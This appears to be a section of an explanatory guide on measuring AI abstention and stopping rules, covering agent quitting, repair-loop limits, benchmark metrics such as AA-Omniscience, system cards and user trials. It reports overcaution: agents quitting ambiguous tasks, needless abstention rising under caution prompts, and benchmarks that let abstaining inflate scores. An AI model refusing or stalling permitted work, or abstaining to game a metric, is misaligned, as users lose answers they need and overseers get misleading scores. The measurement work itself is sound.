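In one example from Bonagiri and colleagues, the task was to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses. The agent with the short prompt noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address. With the longer prompt, it quit and asked which address to use.

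The tradeoff was worse for the models that responded most than the averages suggest. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of about 1 or less out of 3, so quitting could not lower it much.

A more serious limitation is that the safety score measures only the risk of the actions an agent takes, so an agent that quits immediately would get a perfect score even if doing nothing caused harm. Because the tasks were chosen for their risks, the experiment also can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent quit a clear and harmless task.

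Instructions that stress caution can cause needless stops. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that one model abstained needlessly in response to false warnings in 9.8% of 51 cases, and in 86.3% when instructed to put caution first. It still completed 96% of ordinary tasks with that instruction. Needless abstention also rose in the two other models tested.

### Making a repair loop end

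An agent that doesn't quit may keep trying forever, especially if it repairs software, because a failed repair produces a new error to fix. *Reflexive-Feedback Stability Envelope for an In-Process Autonomous Code-Repair Agent* (Assuncao, 2026) describes an agent that runs inside the program it repairs and reads the same log it writes to. The agent reports an error, reads its own report as another error and starts again.

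Assuncao's design ignores the agent's own messages, limits how often the agent can act and groups repeated errors. It also limits the number of repair attempts for each error and sets a waiting period. The agent rejects any patch identical to one that has already failed. Every loop is supposed to end with the error fixed, escalated to someone else or left alone. The published abstract includes no test results.

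If there are at most *D* different errors and the agent may make *K* attempts to fix each one, it must stop after at most *D* × *K* attempts. With 10 errors and three attempts each, the maximum is 30. This guarantee fails if the agent's repairs or messages can keep creating errors that count as new, or if the count returns to zero after each waiting period. A limit on the total number of attempts avoids both problems. Each attempt also needs a time limit, since a single one could otherwise run forever.

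Rejecting identical patches saves effort but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, because it can change one character and try again. The limits belong in ordinary code outside the model, as does the limit on questions in the earlier state table.

Retrying an action can do damage even within these limits. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The payment may have gone through, so a second attempt could pay the bill twice. The agent should check the account first, or give both attempts the same reference number so that the bank can reject the duplicate. If it can do neither, it should stop and report the payment's status as unknown rather than failed.

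## Measuring whether a rule removes errors or useful answers

To tell whether a stopping rule removes errors or useful answers, a tester has to run the same model on the same questions with the rule off and on, identify the answers the rule withheld, and count how many of them were right.

### Running the rule off and on

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will get in use. None of them should come from the calibration set.
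2. Run the model with the rule off and save every answer.
3. Turn the rule on without changing the model version or any other setting, and save the answers it withholds.
4. Grade all the answers, including the withheld ones, without telling the grader which run they came from.
5. Count the withheld answers that were wrong (errors removed) and the ones that were right (answers lost).

In the five-band example, the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 400 wrong. A rule that allows answers only in the top three bands withholds 400 answers, which removes 290 errors but also loses 110 right answers.

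Testing a wrapper that only blocks finished answers takes just one run, since the tester can apply the cutoff to the saved answers afterwards. A rule that stops the model part-way through leaves no answer to grade, so the tester should note where the rule would have stopped the model, let it finish the same trace and grade the result.

Prompts and training are harder to test because they can change the model's answers as well as make it withhold them. The rows in this invented result show how the model did with the rule off.

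| Rule off | Right with rule on | Wrong with rule on | "Unknown" with rule on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 right | 480 | 10 | 110 |
| 400 wrong | 20 | 90 | 290 |

With the rule on, the totals go from 600 right and 400 wrong to 500 right and 100 wrong. The rule withheld 110 right answers, but changes in other answers added a net ten, so the totals show a loss of only 100. Those changes may have nothing to do with the rule, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A second run with the rule off shows how many answers change anyway.

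The fewer answers a rule withholds, the less precisely a test can estimate what share of them are wrong. If a rule withholds 20 answers and 14 are wrong, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 88%. If it withholds 400 and 290 are wrong, the interval narrows to 68% to 77%. Testing a rule that rarely abstains therefore requires many questions.

### Random abstention as the baseline

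Suppose a program withholds 40% of the answers at random. In the five-band example, it would remove 160 errors and 240 right answers on average. Despite the 160 errors removed, the model would still be wrong on 40% of the questions it answered, the same rate as before. A useful rule has to remove more errors than this at the same coverage.

| Bands answered | Coverage | Selective error | Errors removed / answers lost | Same, abstaining at random |
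|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 40% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Top four | 80% | 29% | 170 / 30 | 80 / 120 |
| Top three | 60% | 18% | 290 / 110 | 160 / 240 |
| Top two | 40% | 10% | 360 / 240 | 240 / 360 |
| Top one | 20% | 5% | 390 / 410 | 320 / 480 |

Plotting selective error against coverage shows how well a signal works at every cutoff. Random abstention gives a flat line at 40%. A perfect signal would withhold only wrong answers until none were left, so its selective error would be 25% at 80% coverage and zero at 60% or below. The signal in the example falls between the two.

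Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average selective error across all levels of coverage. Averaging the five points in the example gives about 20%, compared with 40% for random abstention and 13% for a perfect signal. But an operator will use only one cutoff, and a signal with a better average can be worse at that cutoff. Comparing rules at the coverage the operator needs is more informative.

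The point on the curve with the lowest selective error may not be the best one. Lowering selective error from 10% to 5% removes 30 more errors but loses another 170 right answers.

The number of errors removed per right answer lost should also be compared with the baseline, because on its own it can overstate the improvement over chance. Random abstention removes wrong and right answers in the proportion the model produces them, so on hard questions it removes many errors for each right answer. On OlympiadBench, Phi-3's rule removed about eight errors per right answer lost, but random abstention would have removed about five. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's own abstentions removed just under ten, compared with 3.5 for random ones.

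A scoring rule with a heavy penalty can also make random abstention look useful. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer earns, answering everything in the five-band example scores −600. Withholding 40% of answers at random raises this to −360, while answering only the top three bands raises it to +160. Of that 760-point gain, only 520 points come from withholding the answers most likely to be wrong instead of a random 40%.

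### How a good result can mislead

Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, is probably the figure most often omitted. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites First Page Sage research finding that AI platforms that declined more questions also hallucinated less overall. If the hallucination rate is calculated over all questions, including declined ones, declining questions at random would also lower it. The finding would be more informative if the research also showed that the platforms declined the questions they would have got wrong.

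If a test contains only unanswerable questions, a system that always says "unknown" gets a perfect score, so the test can't detect useful answers that the rule removes. Adding answerable questions fixes this, as long as their proportion is close to that in actual use.

The opposite problem occurs with benchmarks that give no credit for "unknown". On such a benchmark, the rule of answering only the top three bands lowers accuracy from 60% to 49%, but accuracy on the answered questions alone is 82%. Both numbers are correct, so a developer could make the same rule look harmful or excellent by choosing which one to report. Reporting the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions avoids this.

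Automatic graders introduce another source of error because someone has to decide what counts as abstaining. For example, a cautious prompt might lead a model to hedge its answers to 100 questions, with replies like "It may have been 1931, but I'm not certain", without changing the dates it gives. If 40 of those dates are wrong and the grader counts hedged replies as abstentions, the measured number of errors falls by 40, even though users still see the 40 wrong dates. The number would not change if the grader counted hedged replies as answers.

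Replies are much easier to grade when the model fills in a separate status field or picks from a fixed list of choices. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, which a program can recognize without interpreting any text. For free-form replies, a person should check a sample from each category, particularly the hedged replies.

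### Gains for most users, losses for some

A rule can beat random abstention on average but do worse than random for one group. In this invented example, a system withholds 200 of 1,000 answers.

| Group | Rule off: right / wrong | Errors removed / answers lost | Selective error, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common topics | 700 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 12.5% → 2.9% |
| Rare topics | 100 / 100 | 20 / 60 | 50% → 67% |
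| Everyone | 800 / 200 | 100 / 100 | 20% → 12.5% |

Overall, the rule does better than withholding 200 answers at random, which would remove 40 errors and lose 160 right answers. But people who ask about rare topics get fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers is wrong. On these topics the model is more confident in its errors than in its right answers, so the rule tends to withhold right answers and let errors through.

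Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this problem in image and text classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Their classifiers had learned misleading shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by the background of the photograph. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups and lower accuracy for some. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

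These were classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so the effect may differ in size for language models. Testers can run the same check on language models by counting the errors removed and useful answers lost in each group, then comparing both counts with random abstention within that group. A group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-question test has only 50 questions, and if the rule withholds 10 of those answers, the result will be very uncertain. Testers may need to add questions from small groups and then weight each group by its real share when calculating the average.

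### AA-Omniscience

A few benchmarks now publish enough data to separate how much a model knows from how often it abstains. One is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), whose net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Wrong answers therefore score worse than abstentions, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

The original test had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the 2025 paper, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which removed questions that were too easy or already public, revised those with errors and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial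 Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models score two points lower on it on average.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one, which is different from selective error. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 58% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was therefore wrong on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions.

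The table applies the same calculation to other models. The wrong-answer and selective-error columns and the accuracy of Opus 5.5 are calculated from rounded figures. Selective error here treats partly right answers as unanswered. The version 1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

| Model and version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Selective error | Net score |
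|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, v1.1 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, v1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra, v1 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, v1 | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 13% | 42 |

On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 and Argon have similar net scores, but Opus gives about 17 more right answers and about 15 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer subtracted three times as many points as a right answer added, Argon would score about 42 and Opus about 13.

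Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions of the test, while Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The new questions may suit Argon's way of abstaining, or Google may have changed the model in between. A developer comparing the two Argon figures could mistake a change in the test for a more cautious model.

Voss reports that an update on November 7, 2026 gave Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Artificial Analysis had published rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon in late October, so Voss may have confused the two models. Voss also describes the figure as how often Carbon hallucinates on factual questions, but the rate excludes every question the model gets right.

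The hallucination rate can improve even when a model abstains at random. In the five-band example, the rate is 100% if the model answers everything, because every question without a right answer has a wrong one. Withholding 40% of answers at random leaves 240 wrong answers among 640 questions without a right answer, so the rate falls to 37.5%, while selective error stays at 40%.

MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, may be an extreme case. It had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1, at 1%, which means that it gave a wrong answer to at most 1% of all questions. Apart from partly right answers, it therefore answered barely more questions than it got right. If it got 10% right, which would be plausible for a model of its size, it answered only about 11%.

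This also affects the company's overall ranking. Its Intelligence Index gives 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. In the five-band example, answering everything would contribute 6.0 points to the index, withholding 40% of answers at random would contribute 6.7, and answering only the top three bands would contribute 8.8. A developer would gain most by withholding the bottom two bands, but could also gain a little by withholding answers regardless of whether they are right.

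Developers could still use AA-Omniscience to test a rule. Artificial Analysis has released a public set of questions, and results on it closely match those on the private set. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score was 0.2 points. A developer could run one model on the public set with the rule off and then on, and directly count the answers the rule withheld.

### System cards

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, now report abstentions as well as errors. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without outside sources. Anthropic found that it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

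Since the net score fell, wrong answers must have risen by slightly more than right ones. If the two models knew the same facts, the additional answers would have been right a little less than half the time. An operator who considers errors worse than lost answers would then prefer Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.1 gets more questions right. But the newer model may have learned or forgotten some facts, so we can't tell from the card how much of the difference comes from abstention.

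The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, has separate sections for factual hallucinations, factual hallucinations in other languages, and questions with false premises. Anthropic is right to separate them, because a model could abstain well in English and guess in another language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview got 60.1% right on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 41%. The summary calls this nearly double, but it is about one and a half times as many. Part of the gain could come from guessing more, which is why the tests also count unsure and wrong answers.

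### HalluHard and longer reasoning

Tests that use short factual questions miss some of the errors that occur in ordinary use. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date, but the patterns are still relevant to testing.

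Reasoning reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning didn't necessarily help. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. For example, if each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 claims has a 54% chance.

A shorter answer could contain fewer errors simply because it makes fewer claims, so a lower error count doesn't show that stopping the reasoning earlier would make each claim more accurate. A test of a limit on reasoning would need to run the same model with and without the limit and count the right and wrong claims in both sets of answers. It should also compare the reduction in errors with the effect of just asking for a shorter answer.

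If 14 of the 15 claims in a long answer are correct, replacing the answer with "unknown" removes one error but also loses 14 correct claims. A tester who graded the whole answer as wrong would count one error removed and nothing lost. A rule for long answers should therefore be able to withhold individual claims, and the test should count each claim separately.

With web search, 7% of Opus 4.5's references on HalluHard's research questions failed because the source was wrong or didn't exist, down from 38.6% without search. But 29.5% failed because the source didn't support the claim, down from 83.9%. A rule that only checked whether each source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

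Errors can also carry over to later answers. Between 3% and 20% of incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, and hallucination rates generally rose with each turn, except in programming. Withholding a wrong answer early might prevent later errors, a benefit that single-question tests would not measure. A false stop might also cause later problems if the user needed the first answer to ask a good follow-up question.

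In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about things the researchers had made up. They guessed much more often about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The researchers suggest that a model may have seen just enough about an obscure topic in training to attempt an answer. A test made of invented names would therefore overstate how well a model abstains on questions about a minor politician, for example. This may also be one cause of the group problem above, since a rule that works well on invented or common topics may do little for people who ask about obscure ones.

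### What comparing models can't show

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a stopping rule, for the same reason that comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini didn't. Even Carbon and Argon, which come from the same company, differ by ten points in accuracy on version 1.1, and this may be because Carbon knows more, abstains less or both.

The published scores don't show what the models would have answered if they hadn't held back. Argon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about half of the version 1.1 questions. If it would have got one in ten of these right, holding back lost about five right answers per 100 questions. If it would have got half of them right, holding back lost about 25. Telling Argon to make its best guess on those questions would give an estimate, as the same instruction did for GPT-5-mini.

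Comparing models helps an operator choose one, but a stopping rule's effect has to be measured on the chosen model. An operator who needs few errors and has a good fallback might prefer Argon to Opus 5.5. A stopping rule added to Argon may then have few errors left to remove, while the same rule on Opus 5.5 could remove many more.

### Testing a rule on real users

None of the studies discussed so far randomly switched a stopping rule on and off for users of a working system. Of the two closest experiments, the one with clinicians used the true diagnoses to decide which outputs to withhold, and the one on financial decisions withheld outputs at random. Neither used a confidence signal. Companies may have run such comparisons privately, but the evidence for stopping rules comes mostly from benchmarks.

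An operator can test a rule before users see any change by running it in the background, recording which answers it would have withheld and sending them anyway. Suppose the rule marks 10,000 answers in a month, and experts check a random 200 of them and find 140 wrong. The rule would have removed about 7,000 errors and about 3,000 right answers, with a margin of roughly 600 either way. The experts should also check a sample of the unmarked answers so that the operator can compare the rule with random abstention.

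Measuring what people do after they get "unknown" requires a randomized test in which the rule is on for some users and off for others. The operator should randomize by user rather than by question, because someone who gets "unknown" may rephrase the question and get an answer from the version without the rule.

A test of a stopping rule should measure whether users end up with a right answer, a wrong one or none, and how much time and money they spend. If 20% of users would end up with a wrong answer without the rule and 15% with it, the test would need about 900 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need many more to detect a difference of one or two percentage points, or to find out whether the rule harms a small subset of users.
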